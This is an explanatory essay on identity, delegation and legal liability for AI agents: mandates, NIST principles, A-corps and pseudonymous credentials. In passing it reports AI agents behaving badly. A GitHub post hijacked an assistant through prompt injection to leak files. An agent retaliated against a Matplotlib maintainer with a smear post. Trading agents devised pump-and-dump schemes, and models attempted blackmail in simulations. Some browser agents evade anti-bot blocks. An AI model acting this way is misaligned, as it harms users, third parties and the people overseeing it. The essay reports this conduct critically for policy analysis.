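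Agents that work through a web browser bypass this system. They click buttons on the page as a customer would, and South says it is nearly impossible for websites to tell the two apart. Even if the marketplace offered excellent delegation tokens, it could still receive orders from agents that don't use them.

### Proof of what the buyer asked for

For payments, the narrower question is whether the buyer agreed to a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of the buyer's instructions. South describes the protocol as having two stages.

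The buyer gives a general instruction, and the system records it in a signed Intent Mandate. For the café, the instruction might be to buy twenty boxes of paper cups from any supplier except the one she has ruled out. When the agent finds a suitable product, the buyer approves the specific purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate for her, provided the purchase meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate exactly. The signatures can use credentials that tie both documents to the buyer's identity.

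If the café owner had approved the cart herself, she could have noticed the two hundred boxes. If she had authorised the purchase in advance, a seller or bank with both mandates could have compared them and rejected the payment. Even after delivery, the documents would help settle the argument, because they would show that the order exceeded her instructions. An ordinary delegation token shows only that she let the assistant place orders.

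But the Intent Mandate has to match what she asked for. If the assistant had misunderstood her and written "two hundred", and she had signed without reading it, the evidence would favour the supplier.

### Approvals that nobody reads

All of these records rest on the assumption that the person they identify made a real decision. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks. The agent might pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds hundreds of times within seconds. Nobody could consider each of those actions, and an analyst who had to approve them all would soon click "allow" without looking. NIST's August post compares this to an attack on phone-based logins in which criminals send so many approval requests that the victim eventually accepts one.

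South and the OpenID group prefer limits set in advance. The analyst might approve a total budget and a list of permitted actions, and the system would ask again only about something unusual. The Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard lets the system send such a request to the analyst's phone while the agent carries on with other work. *AI Identity*, however, concludes that human approvals of this kind can't keep up with autonomous agents.

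Spruce Systems (2026), an identity software company, told NIST that making a human approve a new OAuth connection for each interaction creates unnecessary overhead. It proposed giving agents their own identities and having software grant them permissions for purposes that people can understand. People would see fewer prompts, but it could be harder to show which person decided to grant a given permission. Limits set in advance seem the better compromise, since they require recording only one decision and give the person time to think about it.

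### What NIST is working on

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies and the public how agents should receive authority to act "on behalf of" someone. It also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization so that nobody could later deny it. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

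It proposed to begin with agents inside organisations, where administrators have the most control, and to leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as the one the supplier is dealing with in the café example. NIST's August post explains that consumer services are harder because a shop has little or no control over the identity of its customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The post also says that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one.

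On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors. They cover both consumer and business uses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the principles, each agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for, and others should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should be involved when the stakes are high. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

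NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to build demonstrations and then publish a practical guide. Tracing an agent to "whoever launched it" needs some interpretation in a case like the café's, where the owner launched the assistant and the assistant launched the helper that placed the order.

### When the principal could not have foreseen the act

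Critics can object that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for an action they neither wanted nor could have predicted. The café owner asked for twenty boxes. She didn't know another firm's helper would be involved and could not have examined the model behind it.

The law of agency has long dealt with a similar problem among humans. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an employer may have to honour a deal that an employee had no permission to make, if the other side reasonably believed that the employee had it. The doctrine exists because trade would be slow and expensive if every seller had to investigate what a buyer's representative was allowed to do. On this reasoning, the supplier should not bear the loss for a private misunderstanding between the owner and her software.

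South and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the airline responsible. But Air Canada had offered the chatbot to the public itself, while the café owner was using a product that other firms had designed, so the case supports holding deployers responsible more clearly than holding users responsible. South and colleagues also say it is uncertain how courts will apply agency law to systems that learn and act on their own.

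A better answer to the objection is that the owner can limit the damage without predicting each action. She can't know which supplier the assistant will choose, but she can set a maximum price, and the marketplace can enforce it without understanding the model. If she lets the assistant spend without limit, it seems reasonable for her to bear more of the risk. If the product gave her no way to set a limit, the deployer has a much weaker case for blaming her for the loss.

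Machine-readable limits could also change who pays for a mistaken order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, encourages the parties to a transaction to agree on procedures for detecting errors. If one party doesn't follow the agreed procedure, and following it would have caught an error, the other party may be able to avoid the effects of that error. If the owner and the supplier had agreed that the supplier would check each order against the limits in the token, a supplier that skipped the check and shipped two hundred boxes might have to take them back. South and colleagues think delegation tokens could serve as such a procedure, though they do not cite a court that has accepted one.

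The person who pays first also doesn't have to bear the whole loss. The owner could pay the supplier and then claim against the deployer or the firm that built the helper, but she would need to know which firms were involved and what each had done. This is a practical reason to keep the agents' names in the record even if only people and companies can pay.

Hijacking is the hardest case for this approach. In May 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious post on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, could take control of a user's AI assistant and make it leak the user's private files. A perfect delegation record would identify the user, who had authorised the assistant and was also the victim. Kalyanasundaram argues, probably correctly, that narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but the record would still not identify the attacker. If an agent's actions can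 be traced only to a stolen account or a company with no money, the person it harmed may have no one to collect compensation from.

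## The case for making the AI itself answerable in law

Leibo and colleagues describe an AI system that raises its own money to pay for the servers it runs on. Its owner dies, nobody switches it off, and years later it harms someone. Even a perfect delegation record would lead the victim only to the dead owner. In other cases, the owner might be alive but hidden behind anonymous shell companies, or there may be no single owner, if volunteers around the world wrote the code without knowing how anyone would use it.

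Fully self-supporting AI agents are still mostly a proposal. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, describes a blockchain-based design for agents that hold assets and receive payments directly, which Xu says current agents cannot do. But agents with hidden owners already exist. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib code library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that portrayed the rejection as prejudice, according to Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted with little oversight.

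An ownerless agent could also be useful. People might get used to letting a particular AI settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep doing so after its owner's death. This arrangement could work well for years, until the AI or the world around it changed.

For cases like these, Leibo and colleagues want the law to treat the AI itself as the party to sanction. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that companies, trusts and states already have legal agency without being conscious.

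### Suing the ship

Maritime courts have long dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do enormous damage, and its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies. A claimant can therefore sue the ship itself, without having to find the owner, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). The court can arrest the ship and, if the owners don't appear and settle the claim, order the sale of the ship or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

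Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its core software, as it can arrest a ship. The comparison works better for the capital. A ship is valuable and can only be in one harbour at a time, whereas a program may have copies running elsewhere, and open-source code that is free to download will not sell for much at auction.

A law article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that personhood alone would give the victim a "caption", the name at the top of a lawsuit, but no representative to deal with, no assets to claim and no way to stop the activity. It proposes borrowing more widely from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and driverless cars, which would make a human responsible again and add registration, proof of financial means and a power to suspend the agent.

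### Why not insist on an owner?

Governments could require every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues consider two versions. Under ownership, the AI is property that the owner may sell, change or destroy, and victims take their complaints to the owner. Under guardianship, the AI is a limited legal person, and the guardian has a duty to manage its affairs for its benefit, much as directors have a duty to their company.

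Both versions have problems even when the sponsor is easy to find. An owner can argue that nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the AI decided, and so keep the profits while strangers bear the risk. When the sponsor disappears, the AI becomes either ownerless property or a ward with no guardian. The paper compares ownerless AIs to escaped slaves, whom legal systems treated as property but also as quasi-persons for the purpose of holding them responsible. It concludes that the law needs a default status for the AI itself.

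A sponsorship rule would therefore leave gaps, but personhood would not automatically fill them. Someone who evades a sponsorship rule is unlikely to register an AI as a legal person. A government could also order hosting companies to switch off any agent whose sponsor has died. Both approaches depend on cooperation from companies that agents need, such as model providers, server hosts and banks. Personhood has a clearer advantage where the agent has money that a victim could claim, or does useful work that people want to continue.

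Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two kinds of registration for AI agents that make contracts. The first would tie each agent to a human or company that answers for everything it does. But the usual limits on a principal's liability, such as foreseeability and the agent's authority, would be hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction was "go make $1 million". The second would let the agent sue and be sued in its own name, which would require it to have assets that a court could seize.

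Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a registry should keep records of an agent's bad behaviour. A permanent record helps future partners avoid a cheat. However, some economic models suggest that erasing records can be useful, for example to stop customers from crowding towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. Hadfield and Koh do not settle on a design.

### A fund to claim and a title to seize

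Roman law offers one way to give an agent something to lose. A slave owner could grant a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that an agent must have to cover the damage it might do. They suggest it mainly for agents with a known owner. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a stronger proposal, in which the AI is a legal person with compulsory insurance and its creators are liable only for egregious conduct.

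Suppose the café's purchasing assistant had $5,000 in such a fund. The supplier of the two hundred boxes could claim its loss from the fund without working out which helper had made the mistake. But if an agent with a fund that size caused $50,000 of damage, $45,000 would go unpaid unless the victim had a claim against someone else.

For agents without an owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest making a registration certificate a condition of doing business. The registered title would be the agent's legal address, and a court could seize it. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with that agent or risk sanctions themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a person.

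Seizing the title would stop the agent from trading but might not raise any money for the victim. The paper suggests making identities non-transferable, partly to prevent a market in human credentials that AIs could use to escape sanctions. If the same rule covered an AI's title, a court could cancel the title but not auction it as it could a ship, so compensation would have to come from the fund.

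### Two ways to design the address

Leibo and colleagues sketch two systems for deciding what the registered entity is and who suffers when it does harm.

In the individualist design, an agent is a self-contained unit with a permanent identifier. The registrar checks the code and the identity of any operator, and may take a deposit. If the agent causes harm, it can lose its title and deposit, and the authorities pursue the operator if they can find one. Similar agents that did nothing wrong are not affected.

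In the relational design, an agent's address is its place in a network, such as "the agent that X supervises, that works alongside Y and Z, and that belongs to organisation O". This works even if all the agents are identical copies. To register an agent, its creator must find a supervisor who agrees to monitor it, and perhaps an organisation and a peer group that will accept it. After an agent causes harm, investigators look for the relationships that failed. That agent faces the heaviest penalty, but its supervisor may lose some capacity, its peers may go on probation, and later agents from the same creator may face closer checks.

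In the café case, the individualist design would cancel the ordering helper's title and take its deposit. Cancelling the title would achieve little, because the helper has already stopped running. The relational design would also reach the purchasing assistant, which started the helper and may still be running. This design seems better for short-lived helpers, since somebody is left to bear the consequences. But it is also less fair, because the price helper could be put on probation for missing an error it had no way to see. Its developer might then refuse to let it work with other firms' agents.

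Both designs rely on the companies that provide the underlying models to enforce the rules. A provider would check an agent's credentials, or its chain of supervisors, before letting it use the model. Leibo and colleagues reason that these companies are few and easy to identify, and assume that they already behave properly. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home would avoid the check.

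### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues go further and want the law to be able to sanction an AI even when its owner is known, solvent and within reach of the courts.

One argument for making an AI itself answerable uses the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may make sense to hold Wal-Mart liable, for instance if a manager ordered the killing or ignored obvious warning signs. But it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the company can't watch every employee all the time, while the employee knows what he is planning and can decide not to do it.

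Arbel and colleagues think AI agents put their users in Wal-Mart's position. An agent makes far more decisions than its user can review. Its goals come from its training, the deployer's instructions, the user's request and the situation, and so can differ from what anyone intended. They cite AI trading agents that, without any human asking, developed pump-and-dump schemes, which inflate a share price before selling. In other researchers' simulations, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail.

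Thin identity, the link from an AI's action to a human principal, doesn't help much if the principal could not have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues therefore also want thick identity, which distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting entities that pursue goals. A sanction on the wrong agent will not deter the one that did the damage. By "goals" they mean only that a system reliably acts to bring certain things about and changes its approach when incentives change, not that it feels anything.

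Because AIs can copy themselves, merge and vanish, regulators would struggle to work out which ones share a goal. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that they expect to make the AIs sort themselves by goal.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but an A-corp would have an AI manager. They would require the founders to disclose who owns the A-corp, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

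Each A-corp would have a registry number, and its manager would hold a private key. Anything signed with that key would count as the A-corp's own act. The manager could also issue limited tokens to other AIs. In one example, the manager of "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home network. One copy may look at the settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A bank dealing with one of the copies checks the signature and the limit against a public registry, so it doesn't have to know whether that copy is the same AI it dealt with yesterday.

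An ordinary company can sometimes avoid responsibility for what an employee did outside the job. An A-corp could not do this, because the law would not recognise the AIs inside it as separate actors. If a valid token authorised an action, the A-corp would be responsible for it.

Suppose the café's purchasing assistant ran an A-corp and gave the ordering helper a token. A registered limit of twenty boxes would let the supplier reject the order, as a detailed delegation token would. If the token had no such limit, the A-corp would owe the money, and the supplier could sue it by its number without finding out which helper was at fault.

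The café owner would normally lose no more than she had put into the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability because making owners pay for harms they could not have prevented deters nobody, and because limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still make an owner pay personally if she had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with her own or used it for fraud. Owners who ordered a wrongful act would also be liable. Arbel and colleagues would accept more liability for owners, even unlimited liability, if it proved necessary.

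They don't think voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want the law to eventually require AIs to use A-corps for significant public actions, and businesses to check credentials. A lighter version could start with finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

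In an ordinary sale, the shop would see the A-corp's credential but would not need the owner's name, just as a merchant can accept a card without learning much about the cardholder. A public record of owners would weaken this privacy, since the shop could look up the owner by the A-corp's number.

### Would AIs really sort themselves?

The A-corp provides thick identity only if the AIs inside it come to act as one agent. Arbel and colleagues expect this because AIs need resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds the money that pays for those resources. If its manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the money on those goals or commit a wrong for which the A-corp must pay.

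A competent manager would therefore share broad powers only with AIs that it was confident had the same goals. The authors imagine one copy of Claude assigned to book a flight to Istanbul and another assigned to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other research cars to the airport, then give it more freedom as trust grows. Some managers will choose badly, and their A-corps will waste money and close. The authors expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose AIs work towards the same ends. A fine would then obstruct those shared goals, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to take care.

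The proposal depends on this step, and the evidence for it is thin. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already change their approach when a tool is slow or expensive. They have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal penalties. Responding to a stated penalty is much easier than protecting a company's money for years while judging the motives of other AIs. Arbel and colleagues admit that an AI might not know its own goals, and that even if it did, it could infer little from them about another developer's model.

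They rely on competition to correct these mistakes, but competition removes companies that run out of money, which are not always the ones with conflicting goals. A badly organised A-corp could survive because its product sells well or its owner keeps adding funds, and a well-organised one could profit from harming people if it was rarely caught. When an A-corp fails because of a harm it caused, there may be no money left for the victim to collect.

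Another difficulty is that if an AI's private goal differs from the owner's, the owner could take all the money out as dividends and close the A-corp. The paper concedes this in a footnote but replies that an owner might instead pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. Without that salary, a fine would still matter to an AI whose goal was to run the owner's business well. It would matter much less to the kind of AI that made thick identity seem necessary, one that was secretly pursuing something else and never expected to keep the money.

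*The Static Agent Assumption* objects that the A-corp proposal treats AI agents as lasting entities with stable intentions. An AI might deserve broad powers when it receives them but misuse them after an update. Arbel and colleagues can answer that a company survives changes of staff, and that an A-corp's debts would likewise survive changes to its AIs. But a manager's earlier judgement about which AIs to trust could quickly go out of date.

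Much of the proposal would still be useful if the AIs never sorted themselves. Victims would have a registered company to sue, a record of its owners and signed evidence of what it had authorised. But the A-corp would then be an ordinary limited company whose work is done by software. It would provide thin identity and some money to claim, but no assurance that a penalty would change what the AI did next.

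### Blaming the machine

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues in Undark that even limited personhood would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid blame by saying the bot did it. He writes that an AI can simulate regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, apologise or repair the damage.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering whether to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed a letter against the idea, and later EU proposals left it out (*Tool or Colleague?*). Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard has proposed a ban on AI personhood so that companies can't blame an AI for a car crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid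 criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Schiavi would instead require a publicly named "human-of-record" for each agent. This person would approve a precise list of what the agent may do, have an absolute right to switch it off, and remain answerable even if the agent went beyond the list. That would have helped Shambaugh if the owner of the Matplotlib agent had registered. But an owner who wanted to stay anonymous might not have registered, so the proposal would need the same kind of enforcement as an A-corp registry.

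Leibo and colleagues have a partial reply. They mainly want to sanction AIs directly when nobody can find a responsible human, so in those cases there is nobody to excuse. But if the law let an AI bear the blame whenever its owner could not be found, owners would have a reason to hide. To prevent this, the law should never let a claim against the AI cancel a claim against an owner who is found later. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make owners easier to find than they are now, and that owners who could reasonably have prevented a harm would remain liable.

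An AI agent can be registered without being made a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach in which basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A fuller version would also record the agent's function, its level of autonomy, the data it may use and the deployer responsible for it. Deployers would get legal protections in return for registering. Registration would give victims a point of contact without making the AI a party to the case, but it would not help if the deployer had vanished.

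### Many small companies with little money

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that limited liability already tempts companies to take risks at other people's expense, and argues that similar protection for AI would make this worse. Owners could divide one business among thousands of A-corps, each with only a few dollars to lose.

Arbel and colleagues answer that every new A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and that splitting a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would need people to manage those subsidiaries, whereas an AI could do most of the paperwork itself.

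In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that requiring a minimum amount of capital for each AI entity becomes ineffective because the entities cost almost nothing to create. Owners can split their activity among many entities with little capital, and Zucca finds that even entities of a few units each would preserve most of the owners' protection.

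Shared models make the problem worse, because a single defect could cause thousands of A-corps to do harm on the same day. Their separate funds would then not spread the risk. Zucca argues that in this case the developer makes the most important decisions but bears only a small part of the loss under current rules. He would combine the liability of all entities under the same control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for those defects.

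These changes seem necessary if A-corps are to have limited liability. The public record of owners would help, because a court can't combine the debts of a hundred companies without knowing who controls them. The changes would also shift much of the burden from the AI back to people and ordinary companies.

### Letting AIs own the economy

Some critics worry less about unpaid debts than about what successful A-corps would do with their money. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any rights for AI, including companies run only by machines, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They want humans to keep control of AI systems, but they would still register AIs and require AI decisions to be readable in court so that nobody could use an AI as a shield against liability.

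On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" that AI agents would run entirely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the people who proposed the A-corp, replied that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least let governments see them and take their assets.

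They also criticised the bill. It would require an automated company to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents cause. But it does not create a registry of keys or require owners to identify themselves, so a victim might be unable to tell which company's agent was responsible.

Arbel and colleagues add that governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and could limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record. They also consider whether an AI might behave well for years, build up resources and then turn against people. They expect other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order to help stop it. This is less convincing if many of them run on the same model, because they could share a hidden flaw. Their stronger argument is that a court can freeze money in a registered account more easily than money an AI has hidden, though the court would have to act while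 the A-corp is still small enough to control.

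## The case for identifying agents as little as possible

A registry that lets a court freeze an agent's money also records who uses which agents. People who want agents to identify themselves as little as possible argue that nobody needs that record for an ordinary purchase, in which nothing goes wrong. The café's supplier needs to know that it will be paid and that the buyer has authorized the order, but not which helper agent sent the order or which company built that agent. A signed limit of twenty boxes would have let the supplier refuse the wrong order, even with no name attached.

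Flanagan lists several reasons for identifying an agent, such as working out who is liable, keeping attackers out and serving agents more efficiently. Each requires different information, and some don't require an identity. A website operator who wants to send agents simpler pages only has to know that the visitor is software.

### What a lasting identifier can reveal

Advertisers and data brokers already track people across websites. Flanagan worries that agents would give them much more information, because an instruction to an agent can reveal what someone is trying to do and under what constraints. In one example, a traveller wants a flight that suits a medical condition, fits their budget and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out.

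Nobody involved in selling the ticket needs all of that. Suppose the airline sees the medical request, a price-comparison site sees the budget, and a recruiter's booking page sees the interview. If the agent shows all three the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can link these details. An agent can identify itself as software without identifying its user, but Flanagan points out that the information that services exchange to trust the agent could still reveal who the user is.

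Chan and colleagues gave similar warnings about their own proposal for instance IDs. Services could record which IDs they had dealt with, much as cookies track people across websites, and a long-running agent would reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Advertisers could then try to get the agent to recommend their products, political campaigns could try to sway its user's vote through it, and governments could try to impose rules on particular instances.

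Chan and colleagues also worry about ranking. If some fact about users correlates with fraud, services will want that fact in the ID, and they may then turn away honest people who share it. The researchers compare this to abusive-language detectors that are biased against African American English. Even a fact that did help cause fraud could be an unjust reason to refuse someone. They did not test any of these predictions, but the one about tracking is easy to believe because websites already track people with cookies.

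### Treating the agent as its user

Some opponents of identification argue that a shop should treat an agent's clicks as the customer's own. A customer may visit the shop's website with any browser she likes or ask a friend to order for her, and they see an agent that she has told to buy something as just another way for her to visit. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

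Compulsory identification would also let a large shop decide which agents may work at all, because an agent that has to announce itself is easy to block. The shop's reasons may have little to do with safety. Perplexity responded to Amazon's lawsuit by saying that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with" (The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

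The comparison with a friend has limits. A shop can refuse to serve a friend too, and a friend doesn't make thousands of searches an hour. Comet also sends pictures of the pages it visits to Perplexity's servers, so a third party sees what the customer sees.

Many developers have avoided the problem by not announcing their agents. Of the 30 agents in the Index, the six that browsed under Chrome-like names also used home or local internet addresses, which makes their visits look even more like a person's. The developer of Browser Use, another product, advertises that the product gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity publishes names for its automated visitors, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity visitors that used generic names to evade blocks.

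Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. The latest AI Agent Index lists six agents whose developers say their crawlers obey it, but agents carrying out a user's task often ignore it. For 16 agents, the index found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets access to websites. The index relies on public documents, not tests, so some agents may behave better or worse than these figures suggest. It covers products available by the end of 2025, before Meta launched its Muse agent. The index's website says there are still no established standards for how agents should behave on the web.

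### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its browser agent, Comet, was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that it had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*).

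On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. The federal hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer, and the court held that the user did so, not Perplexity. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges also thought a broader reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

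The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). This is close to the open-access argument, but the judges limited their decision to the facts before them, and an agent that runs on its developer's servers might not get the same result. They also left shops free to block agents by technical means or enforce their terms of service.

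On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, and users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" had violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

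In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims against Perplexity but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported 1 December). No court has yet settled whether a shop can require a customer's agent to identify itself.

### United and Delta

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned unauthorised personal agents from booking its flights. Agents may still compare fares, but a human has to complete the purchase and the check-in. An agent needs the airline's authorisation as well as the customer's permission, and United had not yet made any agreements to authorise agents. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that United changed its contract with passengers so that it can cancel agents' bookings without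 notice.

United gave security reasons for restricting AI agents from booking flights, including exposed login details, unintended purchases and misuse of frequent-flyer miles. It also said that only a human can confirm at check-in that a bag contains no explosives. But a day earlier its chief executive, Scott Kirby, had said, "I don't want to create another middleman" (Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*). A better credential could solve most of the security problems, but Kirby's objection to middlemen would remain. United's policy therefore supports the fear that agents will still need a large company's approval even if they identify themselves.

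Delta lets agents book through a customer's logged-in account and holds the customer responsible, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, described a more cautious policy to a Bloomberg interviewer named Lisa. He said Delta can detect agents and will answer their questions about fares. But he added, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is", and said Delta will allow only what it knows she wants (Shaikh, in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*). Delta can work this way because, unlike a shop that serves strangers, it already has an account holder to charge.

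So far these policies affect few purchases. Engadget reports that agents ordered 500 meals and four rides through Uber in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries.

### A different name for every service

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a compromise from a workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. Each agent would have pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which tie it to a responsible person or company without revealing who that is. Hadfield et al. compare such an identifier to a license plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets someone with a good reason trace the owner through a registry.

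"Pairwise" means that each identifier belongs to one pair, the agent and a single service. For the café's purchasing assistant, it could work like this:

1. The café owner registers the assistant. The registry checks who she is and gives the assistant a private record number.
2. When the assistant first deals with the cup supplier, the registry feeds the record number, the supplier's web address and a secret key into a formula called a keyed hash. The result looks random, and nobody without the key can feasibly work backwards from it.
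3. The registry signs the result, and the assistant shows it to the supplier.
4. On later visits the supplier sees the same identifier, so it can recognise a regular customer or block a troublesome one. Another service has a different web address and so sees a different identifier.
5. If the assistant causes harm, the supplier takes its identifier to the registry. An authorised person there can find the matching record and the owner's name.

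The formula in the second step is short:

```text
identifier = hash(secret key, record number, service's web address)
```

Under the workshop's proposal, a service could ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for more information. The registry would hold a profile with facts such as the agent's model and what its principal has authorised. A supplier of paper cups might need none of this, while a bank making a large transfer might ask who the principal is.

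### What two colluding services could learn

Suppose the café is short of money. The assistant orders cups from the supplier on credit and, on the same day, asks an online lender about a loan. If the supplier found out, it might demand payment in advance. The supplier and the lender decide to compare their records.

| | Same identifier everywhere | Pairwise identifiers | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
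| Do the agent's identifiers match? | Yes | No | There are none to compare |
| Do the address, card or email match? | Yes, if both companies have them | Yes, if both companies have them | Yes, if both companies have them |
| Could timing or internet address give a match? | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Can one company recognise a returning agent? | Yes | Yes | Not from the credential |
| Who can trace the owner from the identifier or credential? | Whoever holds the record | The registry | Nobody |

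Pairwise identifiers stop the companies from finding a match automatically, which matters most if they are comparing millions of customers. The identifiers don't help much once the owner has given both companies her address. An order of paper cups requires a delivery address, so the protection is stronger for searches, price quotes and digital goods.

### Proving a permission and nothing else

An anonymous credential proves that its holder has a certain permission without identifying the holder. A simple version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a message without being able to read it.

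Suppose the café owner's bank issues permissions to spend up to $100 on catering supplies. The bank keeps a signing key, *d*, used only for this permission, and publishes two numbers, *e* and *N*. Multiplication here is "modulo *N*", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*. The numbers are chosen so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original value.

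1. The assistant picks a random serial number and hashes it to get a value *h*. It also picks a random number *r*, and sends the bank *h* × *r*<sup>*e*</sup>. The *r* hides *h*, so the bank learns nothing about the serial number.
2. The bank checks that the owner may have the permission, sets aside $100 from her account, and raises what it received to the power *d*. The result is *h*<sup>*d*</sup> × *r*.
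3. The assistant divides by *r*, which leaves *h*<sup>*d*</sup>. This is the bank's valid signature on a serial number that the bank has never seen.
4. The supplier receives the serial number and the signature. It raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the answer is *h*.
5. The supplier asks the bank whether anyone has used this serial number before. If not, the bank marks it as used and pays.

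If the assistant also uses one of these permissions at another shop, the two shops see unrelated random numbers. Even if the bank pools its records with theirs, it can't tell from the numbers which customer either permission came from. More elaborate schemes let an agent prove one fact from a longer credential without revealing the rest. For example, it can prove that its spending limit covers the price.

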